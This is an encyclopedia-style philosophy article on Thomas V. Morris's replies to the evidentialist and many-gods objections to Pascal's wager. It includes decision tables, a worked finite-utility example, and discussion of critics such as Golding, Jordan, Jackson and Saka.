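# Thomas V. Morris's defenses of Pascal's wager against the many-gods and evidentialist objections

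## Pascal's wager and the two objections

Pascal's wager is an argument that one should believe in God, or try to, because of what one stands to gain if God exists. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal sketched it in notes for an unfinished defense of Christianity. His editors published the notes in 1670, after his death, as the *Pensées*. Older arguments for theism, such as Anselm's ontological argument and Aquinas's five ways, were meant to prove that God exists, while the wager concerns what a person should do without such a proof. Two objections to it come up most often. The evidentialist objection is that belief should rest on evidence alone, so the possible gain is no reason to believe. The many-gods objection is that rival gods, real or invented, could offer the same reward on other terms, so the wager doesn't single out any of them.

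Thomas V. Morris, a philosopher then at the University of Notre Dame, defended the wager against both objections in two essays. In "Pascalian Wagering", Morris (1986) asked whether the argument, as is usually thought, "completely circumvents all considerations of proof or evidence" for God. The essay appeared in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* and, a year later, in his book *Anselmian Explorations*. The second essay, "Wagering and the Evidence", came out in 1994 in Jeff Jordan's edited collection *Gambling on God*. Golding (1996) reports in a review of the collection that Morris drew on his earlier work and again held that Pascal did care about the evidence for and against God.

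The evidentialist objection is that if the wager works regardless of the evidence, it justifies belief that almost nothing supports. The many-gods objection is that the wager would then work equally well for any god that anyone can describe.

### The argument and its arithmetic

The wager occupies one fragment of the *Pensées*, number 418 in Louis Lafuma's edition and 233 in W. F. Trotter's English translation. Pascal begins by saying that God, if there is one, is infinitely beyond our understanding, and that "reason can decide nothing here". He compares the question to a coin spinning at the far end of an infinite distance. An imagined opponent agrees, and concludes that the right course is not to bet at all. Pascal replies, "you must wager. It is not optional." In his view, a person who puts the question off lives as an unbeliever in the meantime, and so has already bet. Pascal's argument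 needs this premise, and Golding complains that none of the essays in the 1994 collection examines it.

Since reason favors neither side, Pascal turns to happiness. Whoever bets on God, he says, gains everything by winning and loses nothing by losing. His opponent objects that a religious life requires sacrifices, so "I may perhaps wager too much". Pascal first supposes that the chances of winning and losing are equal. Staking one life to win two would then be a fair bet, and refusing to stake one to win three would be imprudent, since an even chance of three lives is worth one and a half. But the real prize is an eternity of happiness, and for this Pascal drops the assumption of equal chances. As long as the stake and the number of ways to lose are finite, a single chance of winning is enough, and "you must give all".

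Readers disagree over which of these steps is the wager itself. Ian Hacking, whose 1972 article put the fragment into the language of decision theory, took the argument to work for any probability of God's existence above zero. Golding thinks this is a misreading, because Pascal has already assumed that the evidence is even when he brings in the infinite prize to answer the worry that the wager risks too much, and he never offers that prize to someone who finds God improbable. Morris drew the same distinction, calling Hacking's version the epistemically unconcerned wager and the version that starts from balanced evidence the epistemically concerned wager. Golding is right about where the infinite prize enters the text, but "finite number of chances of loss" is an odd phrase for Pascal to use if he had only even odds in mind. He probably noticed that his reasoning applied to more cases than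 he needed.

The modern statement of the argument uses expected utility, the sum of an option's possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a game costs a dollar to play and pays three dollars if a fair coin lands heads. The player ends up two dollars ahead or one dollar behind, so the expected utility of playing, in dollars, is ½·2 + ½·(−1), or fifty cents. Playing is therefore better than not playing, which has an expected utility of zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Pascal's Wager* gives a version in which p is the probability that God exists, and f1, f2 and f3 are finite numbers whose exact size doesn't matter.

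| | God exists (p) | God does not exist (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f1 |
| Do not wager for God | f2 | f3 |

The two expected utilities are:

EU(wager) = p·∞ + (1 − p)·f1 = ∞

EU(not wager) = p·f2 + (1 − p)·f3, which is finite

The probability does not affect the first line because infinity multiplied by any positive number is still infinity, and adding or subtracting a finite amount does not change it. A person who thinks God as likely as not therefore gets the same answer as a person who puts the chance at one in a billion. If the prize were finite, their answers would differ. A one-in-a-billion chance of a million units of happiness is worth only a thousandth of a unit, which the boredom of a few church services would outweigh.

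At p = 0 the infinite term vanishes, on the usual convention that infinity times zero is zero. That leaves a comparison between f1, the value of a mistaken believer's life, and f3, the value of a correct unbeliever's. The argument doesn't show that f1 is greater, so it gives no reason to wager to someone who is certain that there is no God. The value of f2 is disputed. Some commentators read Pascal as threatening unbelievers with hell and set it at −∞. Others keep it finite, citing his remark that God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than mercy to the elect. The choice hardly matters for the two-by-two table, since wagering wins either way, but it matters more once other gods are considered.

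### Belief by habit

An opponent who accepts all this may still be unable to believe, and Pascal has him object that he is "so made that I cannot believe". Pascal answers that the man's passions stand in the way. The cure he offers is to copy people who were once in the same condition and began by acting as if they believed, "taking the holy water, having masses said", rather than to try harder or study more proofs. Belief, he says, will then follow of its own accord. On this account, to wager is to take up a way of life and keep to it, which a person can choose to do even when he cannot simply choose to believe.

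Pascal adds that the practice will "deaden your acuteness", Trotter's mild translation of *abêtir*, which literally means to make stupid or like a beast. Anderson and Collette (2018), in *Wagering With and Without Pascal*, side with the translators who take the verb to refer to the machine-like part of human nature, which habit trains. The opponent objects, "But this is what I am afraid of," and Pascal asks what he has to lose. Pascal says the convert will be honest, humble and generous, and will give up only "poisonous pleasures".

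Pascal may have expected the regimen to change more than a person's mood. In a passage that Anderson and Collette quote, Morris takes him to have held that how the evidence on God looks to a person depends on that person's attitudes and desires, which in turn depend on habit. The historian of philosophy Daniel Garber reads Pascal similarly and discusses the case of the anthropologist T. M. Luhrmann, who joined occult groups in England to study them. She attended meetings, read the literature and took part in the rites, and in time found herself seeing druids and feeling magical power run through her body. This single case gives some support to Pascal's psychology, but it is awkward for his defense of Christianity, because the same method seems able to produce a belief in ancient gods.

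### The evidentialist objection

The standard statement of evidentialism is *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), by the English mathematician William Kingdon Clifford. Clifford describes a shipowner about to send an old ship to sea full of emigrants. The owner doubts that it is seaworthy, but an overhaul would be expensive, so he reminds himself of all the voyages it has survived, trusts in Providence, and talks himself into sincerely believing that it is sound. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths despite his sincerity, since the evidence he had gave him "no right to believe" that the ship was safe. He would have been just as guilty if the ship had come home safely, though nobody would have found out. From this and a second case, about a society that slanders its neighbors on poor evidence, Clifford concludes that believing anything "upon insufficient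 evidence" is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone".

Clifford applies his rule even to beliefs that endanger no one, because he thinks no belief is private. Each belief prepares the mind for more of its kind, and a person who believes things because they are comforting becomes credulous and encourages others to be careless with the truth. He compares this to theft, where the loss of the money may matter less than society's becoming "a den of thieves". This is the weaker part of his case. He gives no evidence for his claim about how habits affect people, and one carefully considered exception would not obviously make anyone credulous in general.

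In *Pascal's Wager Revisited*, Jordan (1998) distinguishes an epistemic reason for a proposition, which is a reason to think it true or likely, from a prudential reason, which is a reason to think that believing it would be beneficial. The infinite prize in Pascal's table is a prudential reason and does not change the probability that God exists. An evidentialist can therefore object that if only epistemic reasons can make a belief rational, a belief adopted for the prize is irrational even if it harms nobody.

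Clifford grants that we often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence does not yet justify belief, because acting is how we get better evidence. Someone who went to mass in case God exists, and kept an open mind, would not be breaking Clifford's rule. But Pascal recommends going to mass because it brings on belief, and he expects it to dull the critical faculties as well. That comes close to the life Clifford condemns most harshly, in which a man pushes away his doubts and avoids the books and company that might revive them.

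Critics of the wager also object that nobody *can* believe for the sake of gain, a complaint easily confused with Clifford's. In *Pragmatic Arguments for Theism*, Jackson calls this the impossibility objection and distinguishes it from the irrationality objection, that one *ought not* to believe for gain even if one could. The philosopher William Alston gave an example of the first. Someone offered a large sum to believe that the United States is still a British colony would probably be unable to, however much they wanted the money.

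Pascal replies to the impossibility objection in the fragment itself, where he asks only for holy water and masses and leaves belief to come later. This reply makes him more vulnerable to the objection about what a person ought to believe, which is therefore the one Morris has to answer. The more reliably the regimen produces belief in people who lacked grounds for it, the more it resembles what the shipowner did to himself. Garber says that from the outside it looks "too much like intentional self-delusion".

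### The many-gods objection

The eighteenth-century French philosopher Denis Diderot dismissed the wager with the remark, "An Imam could reason just as well this way." In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Duncan applies this remark to Pascal's decision table by replacing the single column for God with two, one for a god who saves only Christians and one for a god who saves only Muslims. If each has a probability above zero, Christian belief and Muslim belief both have infinite expected utility for the same reason, so expected utility gives no guidance between them.

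This is awkward for a Christian apologist, but it does nothing for the atheist, whose expected utility is still finite. Diderot's remark leaves standing an argument for being some sort of theist. A critic who wants to defend unbelief has to find a god who rewards it. One candidate is an all-accepting god, who saves everyone, whatever they believe. That makes the expected utility of unbelief infinite too, though a defender of the wager can point out that the Christian still has more ways to win, under the all-accepting god and under the Christian one. The skeptic-favoring god, who saves only non-believers, removes that advantage. With this god in the table, each row has exactly one infinite entry:

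| | Christian-favoring god | Muslim-favoring god | Skeptic-favoring god | No god |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christianity | ∞ | finite | finite | finite |
| Islam | finite | ∞ | finite | finite |
| Non-belief | finite | finite | ∞ | finite |

An atheist can argue this way without believing in the skeptic-favoring god. The atheist only has to grant that such a god has a nonzero probability, which is all that the any-probability version of the wager required for Pascal's God. Many philosophers think that only contradictions deserve a probability of zero, and the skeptic-favoring god, however peculiar, does not seem to be contradictory.

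J. L. Mackie, in *The Miracle of Theism* (1982), made the point with actual religions, suggesting that the one saving church might be that of the Mormons, or of the worshippers of Kali or Odin. Duncan also finds the skeptic-favoring god in Mackie. James Cargile had shown in 1966 that a critic can easily make up new gods by imagining, for every real number x, a god who likes contemplating x more than anything else. Nobody worships these gods, and few people would count them as live options, William James's term for hypotheses that a person can take seriously as candidates for belief. But the formula does not account for whether a god is a live option, so if p drops out of the calculation for the God of the Catholic Church, it also drops out for Cargile's gods.

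The version Morris had in mind was Michael Martin's. In a note to the 1986 essay, Morris called Martin's 1983 article, "Pascal's Wager as an Argument for Not Believing in God", "one of the best recent explications of this sort of problem". Martin is among the commentators who count damnation as infinitely bad, and on that assumption the critic can do more than force a tie. If the critic adds a god who damns believers, the sum for wagering contains both ∞ and −∞. Since ∞ − ∞ is undefined, as noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wagering for God no longer has an expected utility.

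## Morris's reply to the evidentialist objection

Clifford's shipowner believed his ship was sound when his evidence suggested otherwise. A person who thinks God wildly improbable, but comes to believe for the sake of the reward, does much the same. But a person who finds the case for God about as good as the case against would not go against her evidence by believing. Morris answers the evidentialist by defending the wager for someone in her position, and then argues that acting on it may show her evidence she can't yet see.

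### The two wagers

In *Infinite Return*, Wetzel (1993) reports that Morris thought the epistemically concerned wager, in which the evidence is balanced, far more defensible than the unconcerned one. Morris also challenged the assumption that probability stops mattering once the payoff is infinite.

A finite example shows how much this changes. Suppose that a correct bet on God yields 1,000 units of happiness, and that a religious life takes away 10 units whether or not God exists. The expected net gain from wagering is then p·1,000 − 10. This is a gain of 490 at p = 0.5, zero at p = 0.01, and a loss of about 10 at p = 0.000001. If a religious life still takes away 10 units, someone at even odds should take the bet for any prize above 20, while someone who puts God at one in a million needs a prize above ten million. Wagering at even odds is therefore ordinary prudence, but at very low odds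 it is prudent only if the prize is enormous.

A defender has good reason not to rely on the size of the prize. Jordan argued in his 1998 paper that infinite utilities are incompatible with standard axioms of decision theory, and advised Pascalians to give them up. Antony Duff and Alan Hájek found another problem, which Anderson and Collette illustrate with a coin toss. Someone who believes in God only if the coin lands heads has half the chance of the infinite prize. But half of infinity is still infinity, so the toss has the same expected utility as simply believing. Hájek extended the point to everything a person might do, even devil worship, because there is always some chance of ending up a believer. The problem disappears with the finite numbers, since at even odds the toss is worth 245 and believing is worth 490. Anderson and Collette add that if heaven lasted 10,000 good years, tossing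 the coin would clearly be a mistake, and would remain one however many years were added. They doubt that making heaven endless could make the toss sensible.

Morris thought that Pascal would have accepted his preference for the concerned wager. Wetzel is less sure that Pascal ever distinguished the concerned wager from the unconcerned one. Pascal insists that the wager works at very low odds, and in a nearby fragment he tries to show that something can be both infinite and indivisible by describing a point that moves everywhere at infinite speed. Wetzel thinks the two passages together suggest that Pascal took God's logical possibility as enough to give God some probability, and so to start the argument. The moving point is slim evidence for this, but the remark about low odds is hard to explain away. Wetzel may well be right about Pascal, in which case the concerned wager is more Morris's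 argument than Pascal's, though no worse for that.

### Whether missing evidence calls for disbelief

Some atheists deny that a person who finds no good argument on either side is at parity. *Default Agnosticism* (2021), a paper on which attitude to God should be the starting point, quotes two of the philosophers Morris had in view. N. R. Hanson argued that because theists give poor reasons, we should conclude that God does not exist, just as we do with green goblins and the Loch Ness Monster. Michael Scriven, who used Santa Claus as his comparison, went further: "Atheism is obligatory in the absence of any evidence for God's existence." If they are right, a person who rejects all the arguments for God should disbelieve, even if she finds the arguments against God equally bad, and the concerned wager would have nothing to offer her.

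In his notes, Morris cites a reply by Alvin Plantinga from the 1983 essay "Reason and Belief in God". Plantinga asks why "God exists" and "God does not exist" should be treated differently. Scriven cannot apply his rule to every proposition, because someone with no evidence either way would then have to believe both that God does not exist and that God does. So Scriven seems to limit the rule to claims that something exists. Plantinga answers with a claim of that kind, that there is at least one human being whom God did not create. Plantinga holds that if God exists, then necessarily God created every human being, so any argument for this claim is also an argument against God's existence. If all the arguments against God's existence fail, then there is no good argument for the claim, and Scriven's rule requires us to believe that God created every human being. If the arguments for God's existence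 fail too, the same rule also requires us to believe that there is no God.

This refutes the rule as Scriven stated it, but is less effective against the thought behind it, that we shouldn't believe in new kinds of things without a reason. Plantinga's uncreated human being is not a new kind of thing, since everyone already agrees that there are human beings. If Scriven restricted his rule to new kinds of things, he could still apply it to both goblins and God.

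Morris had proposed a better test in "Agnosticism", a year before the wager essay. According to *Default Agnosticism*, he held that we should move from lack of evidence for a claim to disbelief only when we think we are in a good epistemic position, meaning that we would probably have evidence for the claim if there were any. Looking into a small room puts us in a good position to deny that it contains an elephant, but looking at the night sky doesn't put us in a good position to deny that there are bacteria on a distant planet. Morris argued that we are not in a good position regarding metaphysical claims such as God's existence either.

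P. J. McGrath objected that this would make us agnostic about the gods of Greece and Rome, and about leprechauns. *Default Agnosticism* defends Morris in part. His test concerns the evidence we would probably have if something existed, and if Zeus existed we would probably have some. But the same reasoning may count against a perfect God, who would presumably want people to know of him. The paper also describes a case that Morris's test handles badly, a three-headed hippogriff living on a planet of the star Vega. We would have no evidence of it if it existed, yet most of us are not agnostic about it.

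Pascal has an answer to the point about a perfect God. His God gives signs that are visible to those who seek him and hidden from those who don't, so a person who has not looked is in a poor position to draw conclusions from seeing nothing. Morris says in a note to the 1986 essay that his ground for rational doubt there differs from the one in "Agnosticism", so we can't assume that he applies the earlier test to the wager. The note comes between his references to Plantinga and to the principle of indifference, which suggests that the new ground was also meant to show that a person who lacks evidence for God can reasonably be in doubt.

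### From doubt to even odds

The wager's calculation needs a probability that God exists, and being in doubt does not by itself provide one. The principle of indifference assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when nothing favors one over another. Here there are two possibilities, that God exists and that God does not, so each gets a probability of one half. Morris referred to a recent defense of the principle by George Schlesinger, which he called "impressive".

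But the answer depends on how one counts the possibilities. Someone who distinguishes a good creator, an evil creator, an indifferent creator and no creator gives each a probability of one quarter, and the expected gain in the finite example falls from 490 to 240. With a hundred equally likely possibilities, it falls to zero. Graham Oppy, in *Weak Agnosticism Defended*, lists creators who differ in power, knowledge, character and number, and notes that if all these hypotheses are equally likely, each has an almost infinitesimal chance of being true. The agnostic whose case he sets out still does not *disbelieve* in God, for the same reason that nobody should believe of every ticket in a lottery that it will lose. But her agnosticism does not help Morris, because she gives God almost no chance of existing, so she should decline the bet if the stakes are finite.

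*Default Agnosticism* also reports an argument by Paul Draper, who tries to count the possibilities less arbitrarily. He compares the hypothesis that something mental produced the physical world with the hypothesis that something physical produced the mental world. Neither is more specific, so he gives them equal probability. The hypothesis that a perfect God produced the physical world is a much more specific version of the first, and therefore much less probable. On this view, even odds may suit the vague idea that some mind is behind the universe, but the wager needs a more specific claim.

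Morris's position is stronger if the evidence on each side is substantial and happens to balance, which is how Wetzel describes the concerned wager. Even odds then don't require the principle of indifference. A person could start by giving God's existence a probability of 1 in 100, find evidence that is 99 times as likely if God exists as if he does not, and end at even odds. But she would need to find real evidence for God, not merely reject the arguments on both sides.

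### Agnosticism and the forced choice

Philip Quinn, who followed Morris in the 1994 collection, held that belief in God is rationally permissible when the evidence is balanced, so practical considerations may decide between belief and disbelief. Golding objects that at parity agnosticism seems to be the only permissible attitude. He thinks Pascal can escape this objection because the choice is forced, which leaves a person no option except to believe something on insufficient evidence.

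In the notes to the 1986 essay, Morris quotes the philosopher Peter Geach, who wrote that for believers in an almighty God, everything a person does either obeys, ignores or defies him. Morris comments that ignoring and defying God could both count as acting as if there were no God. This supports Pascal's claim that nobody can avoid betting, because if the prize depends on how one lives, an agnostic who never prays will miss it too.

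But this only forces a choice about how to live. There may be only two ways to live, but there are still three attitudes to take, and the agnostic can go to mass without changing hers. Clifford did not object to acting on a probability. So an evidentialist can accept the wager as advice about how to live and still reject it as a reason to believe. The balance of evidence also does not settle which way of living is better. Randolph Feezell also starts from the religious ambiguity of the world, and argues that being indifferent to certain religious claims has important benefits of its own.

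Some philosophers deny that uncertainty about the evidence requires agnosticism. *Reply to Professor Brinton* defends the view that if we don't know whether the evidence favors theism, favors atheism or is about equal, then belief, disbelief and suspended judgment are equally rational. Brinton had objected with a principle about suspending judgment when the state of the evidence is uncertain. Morris's case is slightly different, because the person he has in mind knows that the evidence is balanced, which makes suspending judgment look even more fitting.

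### Evidence that comes with practice

Morris can avoid this problem if the evidence need not stay balanced. He took Pascal to think that a person's habits affect how the evidence looks to her. If that is right, someone who finds the evidence balanced has a practical reason to take up a religious life. Living that way changes what she wants and what she pays attention to, and she comes to appreciate evidence that had meant nothing to her. The prize led her to start living religiously, but when she comes to believe, she does so because of the evidence, and her belief doesn't violate Clifford's rule.

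According to Golding's review, Morris developed the idea in "Wagering and the Evidence" (1994), where he described the wager's "existential" and "evidential" background. The existential background is the situation of the person deciding, for whom only Christianity and modern atheism are live options. On the evidential side, Morris took Pascal to hold that people who make a leap of faith will find the evidence for Christianity acceptable, and that the wager's role is to help them make that leap.

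Golding agrees that this is what Pascal thought, but he is not convinced that belief has to come first, since hope that God exists, or a generally favorable attitude to the possibility, might be enough for a person to see the evidence. At best, he says, Morris has shown that we have a good practical reason to try to gain a genuine belief. This conclusion is weaker, but it seems to be the one Morris should want. Pascal himself asked the unbeliever to take holy water and go to mass before believing, and a person who goes to mass in hope has not yet believed anything on insufficient evidence. If belief must come first, the evidentialist objection applies in full until the person sees the evidence.

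Daniel Garber accepts that the regimen works but, as Anderson and Collette report, worries that it may work too well. He contrasts it with the conversion of astronomers from Ptolemy to Copernicus, which he regards as rational. Pascal's reasons don't move him now. He can foresee that after enough masses they would, and that he would then consider himself rational, but this prediction gives him no reason now to trust his later self.

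Jordan has defended pragmatic belief against a similar charge of self-deception. He grants that talking oneself into something one takes to be false is a serious problem. But he sees no serious threat when one thinks the evidence is equal on both sides, because one could form the belief knowing how the evidence stands. This is a good answer for a person who continues to see the evidence as balanced. Morris's convert, however, ends up thinking that the evidence favors God, and Garber asks whether she should trust that impression.

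Whether the regimen gives the convert evidence for God depends on how often it would produce the same impression if there were no God. Suppose she starts at even odds, and that nine in ten people who complete the regimen come to see strong evidence for God if God exists. If nine in ten would also see it if he did not, then her seeing it is not evidence either way, and she should stay at one half. If only six in ten would, she should move to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 0.6. T. M. Luhrmann's experience among English occultists suggests that practice can produce vivid impressions of things that most people, Christians included, think unreal, which pushes the two rates closer together. Training does sometimes reveal existing evidence, as when a radiologist learns to see a tumor where others see a gray smudge. But surgeons can check the radiologist's judgment, and Morris would need a comparable check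 on the convert's. Without one, she may come to believe in God without having gained a better reason to.

Anderson and Collette avoid the problem by putting the evidence before the wager. When Pascal's unbeliever asks whether there is any way to see the cards, Pascal answers, "Yes, Scripture and the rest". Pascal also advises against adding more proofs, and Anderson and Collette infer that the man has already heard some. These include fulfilled prophecies, which Pascal says in a passage about Islam that not every religion can claim. Pascal also argues that only Christianity cures both pride and apathy, because it teaches that people are at once great and wretched. On this reading, the regimen only removes the passions that keep the man from accepting what he has already seen to be reasonable, so Garber's charge of self-delusion does not apply.

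Anderson and Collette credit Morris as one of the few writers on the wager to discuss Pascal's proofs, but his wager adds little in their version. If the evidence already makes Christianity likely, the person deciding is no longer at parity, and the prize is only a second reason to believe. If the proofs fail, so does the wager. They admit that the argument from prophecy is rather weak, since it is far from clear to nonbelievers that the prophecies are about Christ. Their reading meets the evidentialist objection more cleanly than Morris's does, but it requires the evidence that his wagerer lacks.

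### Evidence that permits belief

Jackson (2021), in *A Permissivist Defense of Pascal's Wager*, replies to the objection by appealing to epistemic permissivism, the view that the same evidence can make more than one attitude rational. This reply requires neither proofs beforehand nor new evidence afterward. For instance, a juror with inconclusive evidence might be rational in believing either that Smith is guilty or that he isn't. Jackson argues that if one person's evidence can ever permit more than one attitude, many people's evidence about God does. If such a person believes in God because of the stakes, her evidence still permits her belief. Clifford's shipowner differs because his evidence did not permit him to believe that the ship was sound.

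Jackson points to the long history of arguments on both sides, none of them decisive, and to the disagreement among informed people. In a survey she cites, about 70 percent of professional philosophers were atheists and 15 percent theists, but among philosophers of religion about 70 percent were theists. Many people in each camp seem rational even when they know of much the same evidence. But all this could be true if people had different standards for weighing evidence and each person's standards allowed only one answer. Jackson replies that people often change their minds about God, and that most of us would not think ourselves irrational if we held a different view on the same evidence. She also cites Laura Callahan, who argues that people's standards result partly from their choices and commitments. This is close to Morris's point about habit, though here practice changes how a person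 weighs the evidence and need not reveal anything new.

Permissivism would mainly help Morris answer Golding. Parity alone doesn't show that belief is permissible, and permissivism would fill that gap. Morris would also no longer need the evidence to be exactly balanced, since it could lean somewhat one way and still permit belief. But Jackson's argument is conditional on permissivism about a single person's evidence, which she does not defend in the paper. Philosophers who think that a body of evidence supports only one attitude will reject her starting point.

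Exact parity is also an awkward case for her. A person who gives God's existence a probability of one half, and believes anyway, has to say that God exists but that this is no more likely than not. That sounds more like a guess than a belief. Permissivism is easier to accept in the case of someone who thinks God's existence somewhat more likely than not and still hesitates to believe.

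## Morris's reply to the many-gods objection

Invented gods like Cargile's threaten the wager only if it applies to every god with a probability above zero. Morris replies that it need not, because a person who chooses among a few live options and considers how plausible each one is can leave invented gods out.

The two parts of this reply seem to come from different essays. Wetzel attributes the point about probability to the earlier work. The claim that only Christianity and modern atheism are live options is in the 1994 essay. Golding, citing the bottom of page 55, says only that Morris "seems to think" this claim blocks the many-gods objection, so treating it as part of the reply depends on Golding's reading.

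Being able to take a hypothesis seriously is different from having evidence that makes it probable. Grumball (2013), in the doctoral thesis *Pascal's Wager*, quotes William James, who told his audience that a choice between theosophy and Islam would probably be a dead option for them, while one between agnosticism and Christianity would be live, "trained as you are". So what is live for someone depends largely on upbringing, and the evidence may point elsewhere. Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, describes someone who grew up in the old Soviet Union with only atheist teaching and never took God seriously. Franklin allows that this person might reasonably start by giving God's existence a probability of zero, but thinks the probability should rise once the person learns that intelligent people still debate the arguments.

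### A worked example

The probabilities in the following table are invented for illustration. Salvation is worth 1,000,000 units, and the table ignores worldly payoffs.

| | Christian-favoring god (0.30) | Muslim-favoring god (0.05) | Skeptic-favoring god (0.001) | All-accepting god (0.20) | No god (0.449) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christianity | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 500,000 |
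| Islam | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 250,000 |
| Non-belief | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 201,000 |

The four gods have a combined probability of 0.551, so this person is close to evidential parity about whether there is a god. Two of them reward Christianity, which gives it an expected value of (0.30 + 0.20) × 1,000,000, or 500,000. The skeptic-favoring god adds only 1,000 to non-belief, so including it makes little difference. The all-accepting god adds 200,000 to every row and therefore cannot change the ranking.

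If salvation is infinitely good, all three rows come to infinity and can no longer be ranked. To make non-belief finite again, she would have to remove both the skeptic-favoring god and the all-accepting god. Few people would object to removing the first, but the second has a long history. Pasternack (2012), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager: A Decision Theoretic Response*, notes that Origen, Clement of Alexandria and Gregory of Nyssa all endorsed versions of the doctrine that everyone is saved. According to Franklin, some Jesuits in Pascal's Paris held a similar view, that good works done with a good intention might save a person who had bet against God, and Pascal had to ridicule them to keep his own choice down to two options.

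So plausibility can determine the best wager only if the prize is finite or the wagerer adds a rule for infinite prizes. George Schlesinger proposed that, among options with infinite expected utility, the wagerer should choose the one most likely to yield the prize. Here the chances are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.201, so Christianity is again the best choice.

Duncan supports the rule with a pair of lotteries. An urn holds 999,999 black marbles and one white one. One ticket pays if a black marble is drawn, and the other pays if the white one is. Anyone would choose the first ticket, and it remains the better choice if the prize is infinite happiness, although both tickets then have the same infinite expected utility. In *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, Jackson and Rogers use the same odds for two heavens and suggest comparing the rewards by their ratio as time goes on. If every heaven in the table is equally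 pleasant, Christianity's expected total is twice Islam's after any number of years.

Golding is suspicious of Schlesinger's principle. If expected utility gives such poor advice when every option is infinite, he asks, why trust it when one option is infinite and another finite, as in the original wager? This is another good reason to prefer a finite prize. Duncan uses a number large enough to make worldly goods insignificant, and Franklin uses a payoff he calls HUGE, arguing that a finite mind may be unable to value anything more. A finite prize seems to let each sect promise more than the last, but Duncan answers that the number only represents how far salvation exceeds anything in this life, so a sect gains nothing by naming a bigger one. Morris already wanted probability to matter, so he loses little by adopting a finite prize.

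### Gods that nobody has to believe in

Golding's main objection is that Morris applies his live-option filter to the wrong part of the decision table. A live option is something a person could choose, so it belongs in a row, while the skeptic-favoring god is a possible state of the world and belongs in a column. An atheist could benefit from that god's existence without believing in it, or even being able to. Similarly, someone choosing between a tent and a hotel has to consider rain, even though rain is not one of the options.

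Golding is right, and the same point counts against Philip Quinn. Quinn argued in the 1994 collection that the wager still serves a purpose even if God may save followers of other religions, provided that the wagerer finds only Christianity and modern atheism to be live options. But atheism is one of the two remaining rows, so any god who rewards atheists still matters.

The live-options filter works better against gods who reward only their own followers. If Islam is not a live option for someone, she can strike out its row. The Muslim-favoring god then gives no reward in either remaining row, so it drops out of the comparison too. The filter can therefore answer Diderot's objection about the imam, at least for a person who is entitled to ignore Islam, but it does not help against the skeptic-favoring or the all-accepting god.

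Morris might reply that James also called single hypotheses live, meaning that a person sees them as real possibilities. Real possibilities do belong in the columns of the decision matrix, and hardly anyone sees the skeptic-favoring god as one. But the reply is then a claim about how probable that god is, and Morris would need a reason for it.

Jeff Jordan argues that a hypothesis does not earn any probability just by being free of contradiction. "I did not have parents" is consistent, but nobody gives it any chance of being true. We also treat a coin toss as having two outcomes, though the coin could land on its edge. Saka (2001), in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*, attacks Jordan's position at length. Grumball reports Saka's answer to the coin example: if the coin landed on its edge, we would toss it again. The analogy is a poor one for Jordan because a wagerer gets no second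 toss, and a careful person has more reason to think about an unlikely outcome when it would be final.

Franklin has better examples. A court convicts when the evidence leaves only fanciful ways for the accused to be innocent, and a nuclear plant's risk committee keeps taking precautions even though someone can imagine endless further catastrophes. He says a wagerer's probabilities are her own but must have some basis in her evidence. There is no evidence for an invented god, so she should give it a probability of zero.

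These examples don't justify assigning a probability of zero. A juror can ignore a far-fetched story because it is too unlikely to affect the verdict, even if she thinks it has some chance of being true. With an infinite prize, any chance above zero would matter, so the comparison with courts works only because Franklin makes the prize finite. Duncan adds that once a person has any evidence for a hypothesis, she can't give it a probability of zero just by declaring that it isn't live for her. A defender of the wager who makes the prize finite can accept this. In the table, the skeptic-favoring god keeps its probability of 0.001, and betting on Christianity still comes out well ahead.

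### Sincere rivals

Saka's most effective examples are religions that people practice. Grumball reports that Saka wants Buddhism included in the decision table because its practice rules out worshipping a god and nobody can dismiss it as a philosopher's invention. Saka also denies that Pascal's readers had only two options to consider. Educated Parisians in 1660 knew about Islam, Judaism, Protestantism and the pagan religions, and he calls favoring one's own culture "unjustified ethnocentrism".

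Plausibility weighting is a fairly good answer to this. Saka stresses that any one deity is less probable than all the others combined. The same is true of most favorites in a horse race, but one bet can't cover all the others. In the table, the Christian-favoring god has a probability of 0.30 against 0.70 for everything else, yet the best rival bet has only half of Christianity's expected utility. Buddhism would change this person's choice only if she found it more plausible than Christianity, or if it were much better at producing salvation.

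Grumball tries to rule out betting on Buddhism without comparing probabilities. If reincarnation is true, someone who bets wrongly gets another life to try again, so she should use this one on a religion that offers no second chance. The reasoning is sound if every soul eventually reaches nirvana. But it leads to the result that Paul Bartha, whom Grumball quotes, sums up as "Nice gods finish last", because it favors the least forgiving religion.

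Jordan tried to defend the wager against both invented gods and real rivals. Against invented gods, he argued that the established religions belong to living traditions that generations of inquirers have examined, which gives them a weight that a newly invented god lacks. Pasternack replies that earlier generations may have been as intelligent as we are without knowing as much. Aquinas and Newton might be equals in ability, but Newton could learn from Copernicus, Kepler and Galileo. The belief that demons spread disease also had tradition behind it. Jordan's test would also have required the first Christians to reject Christianity, which had no tradition yet. A religion's age may be some evidence that it meets human needs, but it is weak evidence that the religion is true.

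The real rivals pass Jordan's test, so he settled for an "ecumenical" wager, which recommends being some kind of theist without saying which. In the table, Islam beats non-belief, but by only 49,000. Golding objects that Jordan dismissed the all-accepting god too quickly. Jordan wrote that most people see no reason to think unbelief could have infinite utility, but Golding thinks most people who take a loving God seriously would grant some chance that he saves at least some atheists. Golding seems right, and on the infinite version that chance is enough to give unbelief infinite expected utility too. On the finite version it matters much less, because a god who saves everyone gives the Christian the same reward as the atheist.

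The philosopher Samuel Lebens defends ignoring rival religions on different grounds, arguing that some people are blameless, or even praiseworthy, for considering only one religion when they face the wager. For someone with deep roots in a Jewish community, conversion to Christianity may be unthinkable, and she may owe it to ancestors who suffered for their Judaism not to consider converting without overwhelming evidence. In deciding how to live, she need not examine every possibility as she might in a philosophy seminar. Lebens accepts that there will then be many wagers, including Jewish, Christian and Muslim ones.

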